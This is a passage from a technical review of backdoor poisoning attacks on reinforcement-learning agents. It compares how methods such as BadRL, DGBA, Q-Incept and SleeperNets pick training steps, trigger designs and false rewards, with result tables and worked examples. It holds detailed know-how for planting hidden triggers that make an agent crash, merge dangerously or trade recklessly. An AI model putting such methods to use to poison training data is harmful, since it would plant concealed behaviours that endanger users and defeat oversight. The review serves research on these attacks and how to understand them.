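Pong is the fairest test of timing at deployment because both backdoors worked almost perfectly there. TrojDRL's trigger appeared in 2.7 times as large a share of states as the other attack's, yet did somewhat less damage. This supports choosing carefully when to show the trigger, but the advantage is much smaller than in Breakout, where TrojDRL's backdoor had barely formed. A cleaner experiment would show the trigger to the same poisoned agent at selected moments in some games and at random moments in others.

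### How much did the choice of states contribute?

BadRL differs from TrojDRL in its optimised trigger as well as its choice of states. To find out which parts of the attack mattered, Cui and colleagues ran three versions on Breakout:

- BadRL-S is the full attack, with an optimised trigger and control over the agent's actions.
- BadRL-M replaces the optimised trigger with a hand-made one.
- BadRL-W is a weaker attacker who can change observations and rewards but not actions.

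All three versions choose states by attack value. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean return.

| Version | 0.3% poisoned | 0.03% poisoned | 0.003% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL-S | 100% / 23.6% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / 100% |
| BadRL-M | 100% / 0.2% | 93.3% / 83.8% | 4.0% / 98.0% |
| BadRL-W | 100% / 52.5% | 81.6% / 95.7% | 87.6% / 99.3% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points without control over actions and by 96 points without the optimised trigger. The weak attacker still cut the agent's return by 79%, compared with only 1% for the hand-made trigger. The paper's main text describes both BadRL-S and BadRL-M as holding up well with less poisoning, which does not match the results for BadRL-M.

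More poisoning was not always better for the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, all three versions planted a reliable backdoor but damaged ordinary play, and the agent with the hand-made trigger could hardly play at all. An attack that does such damage would fail the attacker's second aim, however often the agent obeyed the trigger. BadRL-W did the least damage, perhaps because the attacker never forced the agent to make bad moves during training.

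The main comparison also includes a variant, BadRL-CE, which optimises the trigger to push the current network towards the target action but doesn't try to make clean and triggered frames change the network in similar ways. The attack's success rate was still 100% in Pong and Qbert, but it fell to 0.4% in Breakout. The attacker scored states in the same way, so changing the trigger was enough to make the attack fail almost every time in Breakout.

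None of these versions removes the selection rule while keeping everything else the same. The missing test is clear if we put the Breakout success rates at 0.003% poisoning side by side:

| Choice of training steps | Hand-made trigger | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| By attack value | 4.0% (BadRL-M) | 100% (BadRL-S) |
| At regular intervals | 26.8% (TrojDRL) | Not tested |

Testing an attack that uses an optimised trigger but poisons at regular intervals would show how much BadRL's success depends on choosing states. If that attack also reached 100%, choosing states would not have helped plant the backdoor at this poisoning rate, although it could still help the attacker decide when to use the trigger later.

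The success rates in the left-hand column, 27% for TrojDRL and 4% for BadRL-M, come from different kinds of states, so they don't show that selecting states made the attack worse. TrojDRL's trigger appeared in consecutive frames, including many in which an ordinary agent might stay still anyway. BadRL-M's trigger appeared only when the best move was to the right and a mistake would greatly reduce the return, so an ordinary agent would almost never stay still. Both rates could come from agents with no working backdoor. The small losses of return, 3% for TrojDRL and 1% for BadRL-M, support this reading.

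BadRL-M, which uses a hand-made trigger, reached 93% success on Breakout with 0.03% of steps poisoned, and its clean return was 84%. The uniform attack in *TrojDRL* reached at least 99% success with 0.025% poisoned and reported no comparable loss. This rough comparison doesn't show that uniform poisoning is better, because the training runs and triggers differed. But it gives no sign that choosing states by attack value makes a hand-made trigger easier to plant, and Rathbun and colleagues later found BadRL-M less successful than TrojDRL in all six of their environments.

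BadRL's early success on Breakout also leaves open whether the optimised trigger would mislead a clean agent. In the published conference version, the success rate is already 76% after 10,000 training steps, although it varies widely between seeds. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned agent would test this. If that agent also stayed still, the trigger would be working partly like the altered images in the attacks by Lin and colleagues.

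### Mistakes that matter only together

Attack value assumes that the agent plays perfectly after one wrong action, so it can miss mistakes that are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Suppose the paddle needs three moves to reach the ball and has four frames in which to make them. The agent can stand still for one frame and still catch the ball, but it misses if it stands still for two. As long as the agent keeps moving, it always has one frame to spare, so every frame has an attack value of zero. An attacker who relies on attack value therefore has no reason to choose these frames, even though two triggers in a row would make the agent lose a life.

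Attackers face a related problem when jamming, or blocking, the signals that keep a machine under control. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to choose when to jam three simulated systems and compared it with a greedy attacker that jammed only when a one-step prediction showed the system becoming less stable. Against a standard controller for a simulated drone, the trained attacker caused a crash in every episode, while the greedy one failed to do so in 42% of them. The trained attacker could also jam near the balance point, which had no immediate effect but made later jams more damaging. On a simple pendulum, planning ahead brought little benefit.

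The comparison with BadRL is loose, because these attackers used no triggers and did not poison training. The greedy rule also accounted for fewer of a mistake's later consequences than attack value, which includes them all. But neither method plans several interventions together, and the drone result suggests that doing so can matter when a system can recover from a single disturbance.

Some newer attacks on trained agents take several steps into account. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a multi-step attack on teams of agents. The attacker uses a planner to look at 20 possible starting times and favours those with the largest total drop in $Q$ over the attack. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Yu and colleagues make each change to the agent's input depend on the changes before it. They report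 an improvement of about 3% over an earlier attack that already took future rewards into account. The benefit of planning a sequence therefore seems to vary widely between tasks, and no one has yet shown how much it would add to BadRL.

### What the attacker needs to know

To compute attack values, the attacker has to know how well the agent could do after each action. Cui and colleagues assume the attacker can run a simulator of the clean task for as many rounds as they want. For example, they suggest that someone attacking a self-driving car could collect data by driving their own car in similar areas. They call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses.

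Rathbun and colleagues consider this requirement much stronger than it sounds, because the attacker needs full access to the victim's clean environment, which is unlikely if a company has built that environment for its own use. The objection is weaker for Atari, since anyone can run the same games. For the same reason, we can learn little from the Atari results about an attacker whose simulator differs from the real task.

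Small errors in the simulator may not matter, because the attacker only needs to rank the states correctly. In the five-step example, the second-highest attack value is 5.0 and the third-highest is 0.5. Even if every value were wrong by 2 points, the attacker would still choose steps 3 and 5. The choice would be much less reliable in a task where most mistakes were about equally harmful, or where the simulator was wrong about the rare, dangerous states the attacker most wants to find.

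Timing the trigger after training is difficult in practice because the attacker has to see what the agent sees, estimate the attack value and insert the trigger within a single step, before the agent acts. An attacker who has broken into the agent's camera feed might manage this, but one who can only leave a sticker by the road cannot choose the frame in which the agent will see it, and would need a backdoor that also works in ordinary states.

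## How do attackers find the steps that most affect learning?

Attack value is hard to obtain without a copy of the clean task, so other attackers use numbers that reinforcement learning already produces. An attacker with access to the training machine can read PPO's advantage estimates before each update and look for the steps that will change the policy most. These estimates measure how much the agent will learn from the actions it took, rather than how much reward it would lose by taking a wrong one.

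### Why a large advantage moves the policy further

In each update, PPO adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage. This leaves out the clipping rule, which only matters once the policy has moved. At the start of the update the two policies are identical, and a single step contributes

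$$\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

to the gradient. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the recorded action more likely. The advantage multiplies it, so doubling the advantage doubles the push. A step with an advantage of −3 pushes as hard as a step with +3, but in the opposite direction, which is why attackers rank steps by the absolute value.

The second factor also varies in size. A network that chooses among a few actions gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on one step changes the score of the recorded action in proportion to $\hat{A} \times (1 - \pi(a \mid s))$. The term in brackets is 0.75 if the agent picks evenly among four actions, but 0.01 for an action it already takes 99% of the time. Ranking steps by advantage alone leaves out this difference. This is usually harmless, because an action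 the agent takes 99% of the time makes up nearly all of the average it is compared with, so its true advantage is normally close to zero, although its estimated advantage can still be large by chance.

A similar argument applies to networks that estimate $Q$. Qiu and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the gap between the network's prediction and an estimate that includes one more step of experience. Training reduces $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2$, whose gradient is $-\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$, so the steps that the network predicts worst change it most. To justify ranking steps by $|\delta|$ alone, Qiu and Li assume that $\nabla_\theta Q$ varies smoothly, and they leave out a matrix that describes how the loss curves because it would take too much computation. They call the resulting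 priority mathematically optimal, but that claim depends on these simplifications.

### The five steps again

The table below adds advantages to the five-step example, in which the attacker can poison two steps.

| Step | Attack value | Advantage | Absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

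An attacker who ranks steps by absolute advantage poisons steps 2 and 4, while one who ranks by attack value poisons steps 3 and 5. The choices don't overlap because advantage measures the action the agent took, while attack value measures the target action, even if the agent didn't take it. At step 2, the target action would do almost no harm, but the agent took a different action that turned out much worse than usual. At step 4, it made a much better move than usual. At step 3, the target action of standing still would be disastrous, but the agent moved as it usually does, so it has little to learn from that step.

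Attack values depend only on the task and stay the same, but advantages change as the agent learns. For example, once the agent stops making the mistake at step 2, that mistake no longer appears in its experience. An attacker who uses advantages therefore has to recalculate them for each new batch.

### DGBA and the top 5% of each batch

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes DGBA, an attack on a robot that combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The attacker can put a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but can't control the laser readings, which differ from run to run. Huang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator alongside the policy to produce many versions of the patch, so that the agent would learn to respond to the whole range.

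The agent first learns to navigate normally, and the attack takes place while it continues training. In each round, the agent collects 2,048 steps and PPO estimates their advantages. The attacker ranks the steps by absolute advantage and selects the top 5%, or 102 steps. PPO updates the policy on the whole clean batch. The attacker then adds patches to the images from the 102 steps and runs a separate update, which pulls the robot's speed and turning rate towards those of the target behaviour.

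That separate update weakens the case for the selection rule. The policy gradient gives a step with a large advantage a large effect on the ordinary PPO update, but the attacker's update does not use the advantage. It gives all 102 chosen steps the same weight, and would have given a step with zero advantage that weight too. If the rule helps, it must be because of what the chosen scenes have in common. In this task the robot earns a small reward for driving forward, loses some of it near obstacles and gets −1 for a collision, so the largest advantages probably occur close to obstacles. An attacker using attack value might choose much the same scenes.

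The update also requires more access than Huang and colleagues' threat model allows. They describe an attacker who can only add visual triggers to a small fraction of the training data, but running an extra update with a different loss requires control of the training procedure.

Huang and colleagues trained all the agents in a simulator, then tested them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. Clean success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. Attack success is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour (turning left, turning right, driving straight on or stopping) after seeing the patch. They tested PPO and TRPO, an older related algorithm that strictly limits how far each update can change the policy.

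| Attack | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA's success rate was about 26 percentage points higher than BadRL's on PPO and 30 points higher on TRPO, with the same 5% poisoning rate. Results on a physical robot, like these, are rare in this literature, but they are weak evidence for ranking by advantage because the attacks also used different triggers. When DGBA used a single fixed patch, its success rate fell to 43.4%, below BadRL's. The three older attacks also depend on false rewards, which Huang and colleagues' attacker is not supposed to write, so the comparison depends on how they adapted those attacks.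 SleeperNets came last here, although it was by far the best of the three in the Highway Merge experiment.

### Return-to-go and temporal-difference error

An advantage estimate has to look some distance ahead, because the benefit of a good move may arrive much later. The return-to-go looks all the way to the end. It is the return $G_t$ that the agent actually earned from a given step onwards, so only an outer-loop attacker can compute it. The temporal-difference error looks one step ahead and relies on the agent's value estimates for the rest:

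$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the agent makes the decisive move at step 3 of a new five-step episode and earns 10 points at the end, with no discounting.

| Step | Reward | Estimated value | Return-to-go | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | +4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | +1 |

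The return-to-go is 10 at every step, so it shows that the episode went well but not which move was responsible. The temporal-difference error is largest at step 3, where the agent's value estimate rose from 5 to 9, but this signal is reliable only if those estimates are right. If the agent had wrongly valued step 4 at 5, the error of +4 would have appeared at step 4, after the decisive move. The return-to-go would have been the same, because it doesn't use value estimates.

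*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents SpecDRL, an attack that selects steps using both quantities. Scoring steps this way can favour those that were surprising and came before a high return. SpecDRL places its trigger in the parts of the input the agent is least sensitive to, and adjusts the false rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent. On 12 Atari games, its success rate was close to 100%, and the agents learned the backdoor faster and kept their normal performance.

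SpecDRL's success rate is weak evidence for its selection rule, because TrojDRL had already done about as well on Atari games with steps chosen at regular intervals. Faster learning would be better evidence that the chosen steps matter, but SpecDRL's trigger and rewards could also have contributed to it, as the optimised trigger did in BadRL.

### Ranking a fixed dataset by temporal-difference error

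In offline reinforcement learning, an attacker can score every step before training begins. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, train their own $Q$ network on the clean dataset and compute

$$\left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right|$$

for each step. They poison the 5% of steps with the largest values, adding a trigger to the state, replacing the action with one that the network rates poorly, and writing in a high reward.

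Zhao and colleagues tested whether the order of the list matters by comparing the effects of poisoning the top 5% and the next 5%. They used datasets for three simulated robots and measured the trained agent's return when the trigger appeared on some of its steps. With a trigger on every tenth step, the walking robot earned 452 if the attacker had poisoned the top 5%, and 1,580 if it was the next 5%. Without triggers, those agents earned 3,430 and 3,087, respectively.

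The walking robot gave the most favourable result. Zhao and colleagues tried six trigger patterns on each robot, and poisoning the top 5% of steps did more damage than poisoning the next 5% in 13 of the 18 cases. The reverse happened on a hopping robot with a trigger on every twentieth step, where the agent earned 1,377 after poisoning of the top 5% and 810 after poisoning of the next 5%. The results show that steps with larger errors tended to be better choices, but they don't support Zhao and colleagues' stronger conclusion that an attacker's influence falls rapidly outside the top 5%.

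The theory has the same gap here as in DGBA. Qiu and Li's derivation concerns a step's influence when the network trains on it as recorded, but the attacker in *CS-GBA* overwrites the state, action and reward before the victim sees them, leaving only the next state unchanged. The original step may have had a large error because of an unusual reward, for example, which the attacker has since replaced.

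### Q-Incept and the outcome of the original step

Q-Incept, the attack from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, directly uses what happened after the step it poisons. This is necessary because a false reward within the task's normal range often can't outweigh the real consequences of a bad action.

To illustrate the problem, the paper uses a state with two actions. An ordinary action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary action has a value of 99. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the target action's value to at most 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often, as the strong attacker in *TrojDRL* does, does not change its value.

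The Q-Incept attacker instead waits until the agent has taken the ordinary action and the episode has ended. The attacker then adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The record now pairs the target action, which the agent never took in that state, with the good outcome that followed the ordinary action. The target action therefore appears to be worth 99, plus a bonus of 1.

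Relabelling only helps if the original action went well, so the attacker needs a score to find such steps. Q-Incept trains its own DQN network, $\hat{Q}$, on the agent's unaltered experience and computes

$$F(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[\hat{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

The second term is the average estimated value under the agent's policy, which the attacker approximates by assuming that the agent favours actions with high $\hat{Q}$. The resulting score is close to an advantage, but the formula as written averages over states as well as actions, so an ordinary move in a very promising state can score highly even though its advantage would be near zero.

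After each episode, the attacker does the following:

1. Choose a share $\beta$ of the steps, favouring those where the absolute value of $F$ is large.
2. Add the trigger to each chosen state.
3. If $F$ is positive, change the recorded action to the target action.
4. Write in the highest reward seen so far if the recorded action is now the target action, and the lowest if it is not.
5. Adjust the reward of the step before, within the same limits, to offset the effect of the false reward on that step.

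The attacker chooses how to alter a step based on the sign of its score. If we use the advantages from the five-step example in place of $F$, step 4 has a score of +2.5, so the attacker relabels the good move as the target action and gives it the highest reward. Step 2 has a score of −3.0, so the attacker leaves the bad move unchanged, provided it wasn't the target action, and gives it the lowest reward. From these two steps, the agent learns that when the trigger is present, the target action earns a high reward and another action earns a low one.

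In most environments, the attacker relabelled the action in about half of the poisoned steps. In CAGE-2, the network-defence task, the share rose from about half to about 87% by the end of training.

Of the attacks in this section, Q-Incept has the clearest link between its score and the effect of the poisoned step, because the outcome that gave the step its score stays in the record. A rough calculation shows why choosing steps matters more when the attacker's rewards are limited. Suppose the attacker relabels a step and raises its reward by 1, and the network assigns the triggered state the same value as the clean one. The target action's estimated advantage is then 3.5 if the attacker chose step 4 and 1.1 if the attacker chose step 1, a threefold difference. With a bonus of 40, like the one in the Highway Merge experiment, the figures would be 42.5 and 40.1, so the choice of step would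 matter much less.

The paper also proves that the environment can be altered so that the target action is always best in a triggered state and the best policy for clean states is unchanged, even with limited rewards. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true action values and can make the environment behave as though the agent had taken the best action. Relabelling the record with estimated values approximates this.

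### Sampling by weight or taking the top of the list

DGBA always takes the steps with the largest scores. Q-Incept draws steps at random, with the probability of each one proportional to $e^{|F|}$. Using the five advantages again, the chances on the first draw are:

| Step | Absolute score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 34% |
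| 5 | 0.2 | 3% |

An attacker who draws two different steps this way gets steps 2 and 4 about 71% of the time. Otherwise, the sample includes at least one low-scoring step.

The purpose of varying the poisoned steps is to cover more of the states the agent can meet. Q-Incept is meant to make the agent take the target action wherever the trigger appears, and its success rate is averaged over all states. If every poisoned step came from the moments before a crash, the agent might learn to respond to the trigger only in similar scenes.

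A strict list of the highest-scoring steps can be narrow because neighbouring steps often have similar scores. PPO usually estimates a step's advantage by adding up the temporal-difference errors of that step and later ones, giving less weight to those further ahead. In the episode with the decisive move at step 3, a weight that shrinks by 5% per step gives advantages of 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Steps 1 and 2 would take up places on the list because they score almost as high as step 3, although nothing happened in them. In a video game, these three steps might be nearly identical frames.

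A narrow selection may be less of a problem for DGBA. Its tests measure only whether the robot responds to a patch placed along its route, which is easier to achieve than obedience in every possible state. DGBA also selects new scenes for every batch, so the selection changes as the robot encounters different situations.

Q-Incept is more selective when the rewards are on a larger scale. If the scores in the table were ten times smaller, the chances would range only from 18% to 24%. If they were ten times larger, step 2 would be the first choice more than 99% of the time. The same formula could therefore select steps almost at random in one task and much like DGBA's strict list in another.

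### Q-Incept's results in seven environments

The experiments compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL on PPO agents, holding all three attacks to the same limits on false rewards. Each result is an average over five training runs. The last two columns show Q-Incept's results with fewer poisoned steps.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Lower rate | Q-Incept at lower rate |
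|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 0.05% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 0.05% | 100% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 89.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 0.1% | 60.1% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 53.0% |

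The advantage over the older attacks is largest where a single action can have serious consequences. In Breakout, standing still often does no harm, so a small bonus was enough and all three attacks worked. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately. A capped bonus can't offset that loss, but a record in which moving down led to a good outcome can.

Q-Incept still becomes much less reliable when it poisons too few steps. In CAGE-2, halving the poisoning rate cut the attack's success from 93% to 31%, while raising the rate to 1.5% increased success to 100%. In Qbert, success fell from 98% at a poisoning rate of 0.03% to 21% at 0.01%. The Pacman result at 0.1% had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, which suggests that the attack worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others.

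SleeperNets and TrojDRL sometimes did better with fewer poisoned steps. In Frogger, the success rate of both attacks rose from below 5% to about 45% when the poisoning rate fell from 0.3% to 0.1%. With capped rewards, the target action is still a bad choice in many triggered states, and more poisoned steps may give the agent more chances to learn this.

Q-Incept is the only one of the three attacks that relabels actions, and without relabelling its success in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%, so these results don't isolate the effect of choosing steps. The results do suggest that the quality of the score matters. In Highway Merge, training lasts only 100,000 steps, which leaves the attacker's network little time to learn. When the attacker began with a network already trained on the task, success rose from 62% to 93%. A better network improves both the choice of steps and the choice of which actions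 to relabel, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A step's score can also go out of date while the step sits in DQN's replay buffer, because the agent's policy and the attacker's estimates keep changing. The attacker therefore poisoned steps when the algorithm drew them from the buffer, using current scores. On Qbert, Q-Incept reached a 93% success rate against DQN agents at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 89% at 1%, compared with 100% against PPO agents at 0.1%.

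### How well do these scores predict influence?

A large advantage estimate may be wrong. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied unpoisoned PPO agents and measured whether each recorded step pushed the policy towards a higher or lower return. To check the advantage estimates in FrozenLake, a small grid game, they replayed the game many times from each state and action and averaged the results. The estimates for the most harmful steps had large errors, and many had the wrong sign, including high positive estimates for some poor moves.

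An attacker who ranks steps by absolute advantage will pick some steps whose advantages are very badly estimated, along with the most important ones. This may do little harm to DGBA, because the attacker's update doesn't use the advantage or its sign. But a wrong sign can harm a Q-Incept attack, because the attacker may relabel a move that went badly as the target action. The agent will then train on data in which the target action leads to a bad outcome.

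Hu and colleagues also found that once an agent had nearly finished learning, most steps had almost no influence and the differences between them were mostly noise. DGBA starts from an agent that already navigates well, so it may make many of its rankings in this phase.

Even a correct estimate of a step's influence covers only the next update. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tracked the influence of single steps over many rounds of training in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Some steps that steadied the lander appeared harmful at the next update but improved the agent in the long run, while others appeared helpful but harmed it in the long run. Scores based on a single round tended to overrate steps late in an episode.

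Liu and colleagues then tested how well such scores predict the effect of removing data. They removed groups of steps from two consecutive rounds of training on simulated robots, retrained the agents, and compared the resulting changes with the predictions. On a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, a standard score based on single updates reached 0.06 for a four-legged robot and 0.14 for a running one. Their method, which tracks influence through later updates, reached 0.19 and 0.22.

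Neither study involved a backdoor, and an attacker only needs to find steps that are better than average for planting one. But unlike absolute advantage, both scores in Liu and colleagues' test account for the direction in which a step pushes the network's weights, and even the better one only weakly predicted the effect of removing steps.

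## Does selecting steps work better than choosing them at random?

Selecting steps with a score that only weakly predicts influence could still work better than choosing them at random, but the published comparisons conflict. SleeperNets picks steps at random, yet it beat BadRL, which selects them, in all six environments where Rathbun and colleagues tested both. Two other attacks became much weaker when their designers replaced selection with random choice. The results may differ because of how each attack makes the target action attractive, since fixed false rewards work worst in the kind of state that BadRL selects.

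### How SleeperNets works

In the attack that Rathbun and colleagues designed, the attacker does the following after each episode:

1. Draw a share $\beta$ of the steps at random, with the same chance for every step.
2. Add the trigger to each chosen state, and leave the recorded action alone.
3. Add up the discounted rewards that the agent went on to earn, as an estimate of $V(s_{t+1})$, the value of the next state.
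4. Replace the reward with $c - \alpha\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ if the agent took the target action, and with $-c - \alpha\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ if it did not.
5. Adjust the reward of the step before, to offset the effect of the false one.

The bonus $c$ is a fixed amount. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the expected future the attacker cancels.

The published SleeperNets algorithm picks the steps to poison uniformly at random and uses the finished episode only to set the rewards. In their 2026 paper on DGBA, Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that the attacker looks at completed episodes and then "selects critical states and rewards to poison". The mistake is easy to make because Rathbun and colleagues point out that an outer-loop attacker could use a finished episode to decide which steps to poison.

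### SleeperNets against TrojDRL and BadRL

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on PPO agents, with three training runs per setting. The attacks all used the same hand-made trigger and the same poisoning budget in each environment. The researchers tried two sizes of bonus and reported the better result. They chose target actions that could do a lot of damage in the wrong state.

| Environment | Target action | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL-M |
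|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | Move right | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a price fall | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

SleeperNets shows that an attacker can plant a reliable backdoor without selecting steps. But it also differs from BadRL in its rewards and in editing the record after the episode, so its success doesn't mean that selection is useless.

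The last two columns compare more similar attacks. TrojDRL and BadRL-M both write a fixed bonus or penalty during the episode, but TrojDRL ignores the state while BadRL-M poisons only where the attack value is high. TrojDRL did better in every environment. When we compare results at the same bonus size, it did better in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Car Racing with the smaller bonus, where BadRL-M averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. With three runs, the attack probably worked in one and failed in the other two.

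### Why costly states resist a fixed bonus

TrojDRL and BadRL write a reward of $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other action. The false reward replaces only the reward for that one step, so the agent still learns from whatever happens next. Let $F_+$ be the value of the state that follows the target action, and $F_{\text{best}}$ the value of the state that follows the best alternative. In a triggered state, the two actions are worth

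$$Q(\delta(s), a^+) = c + \gamma F_+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(\delta(s), a_{\text{best}}) = -c + \gamma F_{\text{best}}$$

The agent therefore prefers the target action only if

$$2c > \gamma\,(F_{\text{best}} - F_+)$$

The right-hand side is the discounted future value that the agent gives up by taking the target action. It is close to the attack value, which also includes the step's real reward but omits the discount factor.

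To apply this to the five-step example, we treat each attack value as future value the agent gives up. With $c = 1$, the false rewards favour the target action by 2.

| Step | Future value given up | Is a bonus of 1 enough? | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Yes | More than 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Yes | More than 0.05 |
| 3 | 6.0 | No | More than 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | More than 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.0 | No | More than 2.5 |

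An attacker who ranks steps by attack value chooses steps 3 and 5, the only two where the bonus is too small, while one who ranks them by absolute advantage chooses steps 2 and 4, where it is large enough. The numbers are invented, but the problem with attack value is general. A state gets a high attack value because taking the target action there greatly reduces the return, and the bonus has to outweigh that reduction.

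Rathbun and colleagues proved that a fixed bonus can fail. In their example, which is much like the two-action one used to motivate Q-Incept, the agent gives up a long run of future rewards by taking the target action. A year later, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* suggested that BadRL without its optimised trigger often does worse than TrojDRL because it poisons the most important states, which are the "hardest to poison". Neither paper tests this explanation, and using the inequality to account for BadRL's results is an inference.

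In SleeperNets, the attacker subtracts the expected future from the false reward. If $\alpha = 1$ and the estimate is right, the future cancels out and the two actions are worth $c$ and $-c$ in every state. For smaller values of $\alpha$, the condition becomes

$$2c > (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,(F_{\text{best}} - F_+)$$

When $\alpha = 1$, no state is too costly, and the attacker has much less to gain or lose by selecting.

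On Car Racing, with a bonus of 10 and steps chosen at random, SleeperNets succeeded 22% of the time with $\alpha = 0$, 74% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% with $\alpha = 1$. The attacker chose steps the same way each time, so the whole improvement came from the rewards. Cancelling future rewards was less effective on Highway Merge with a bonus of 5, where success stayed between 28% and 34% whatever the value of $\alpha$. The estimate of those rewards comes from a single episode, so it can be far from the true value, and the error may outweigh a small bonus.

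### Why Breakout is easy to poison and Highway Merge is hard

In Breakout, the paddle usually has time to recover from one wrong move, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero in most frames and a small bonus is enough. SleeperNets reached 100% on Breakout with a bonus of 1 and no adjustment for the future.

The inequality also predicts that BadRL-M should need a larger bonus than TrojDRL, since it poisons the few frames in which a wrong move is costly. That is what happened when Rathbun and colleagues raised the bonus from 1 to 5:

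| Environment | Attack | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Breakout | BadRL-M | 40.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | TrojDRL | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Qbert | BadRL-M | 15.1% | 47.3% |

How easily the agent can recover from the target action also seems to explain differences between the other environments. In bitcoin trading, the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day, so the target action risks only one day's change in price. Rathbun and colleagues think this is why most attacks worked there, even though the target action was to bet against bitcoin during a boom. In Safety Car, the robot accelerates weakly, so one step of acceleration may do little harm.

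Highway Merge is at the other extreme. The agent should move left, and if it merges right at the wrong moment it may hit another car, which ends the episode and all further reward. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks* gives two more reasons why the task is hard to poison. The task's ordinary rewards are all positive, so an attacker who stays within the normal range can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task very quickly, which leaves little time for the attack.

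The inequality explains well why SleeperNets and TrojDRL nearly always failed on Highway Merge when that paper limited false rewards to the normal range. The agent earns its 15 or so points a little at a time, so no single reward can make up for a crash early in the episode. CAGE-2 was also very hard to poison, but the reasons are less clear. The paper suggests this may be partly because the task has many possible actions and the target action, doing nothing, is always a poor choice.

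The inequality does not explain BadRL-M's 0.2% on Highway Merge in the original comparison. The bonus there was 40, so the false rewards favoured the target action by 80, more than five times what the agent earns in a whole episode. A bonus that large should have been enough in every state, but BadRL-M stayed at 0.1% or 0.2% for every bonus from 10 to 50.

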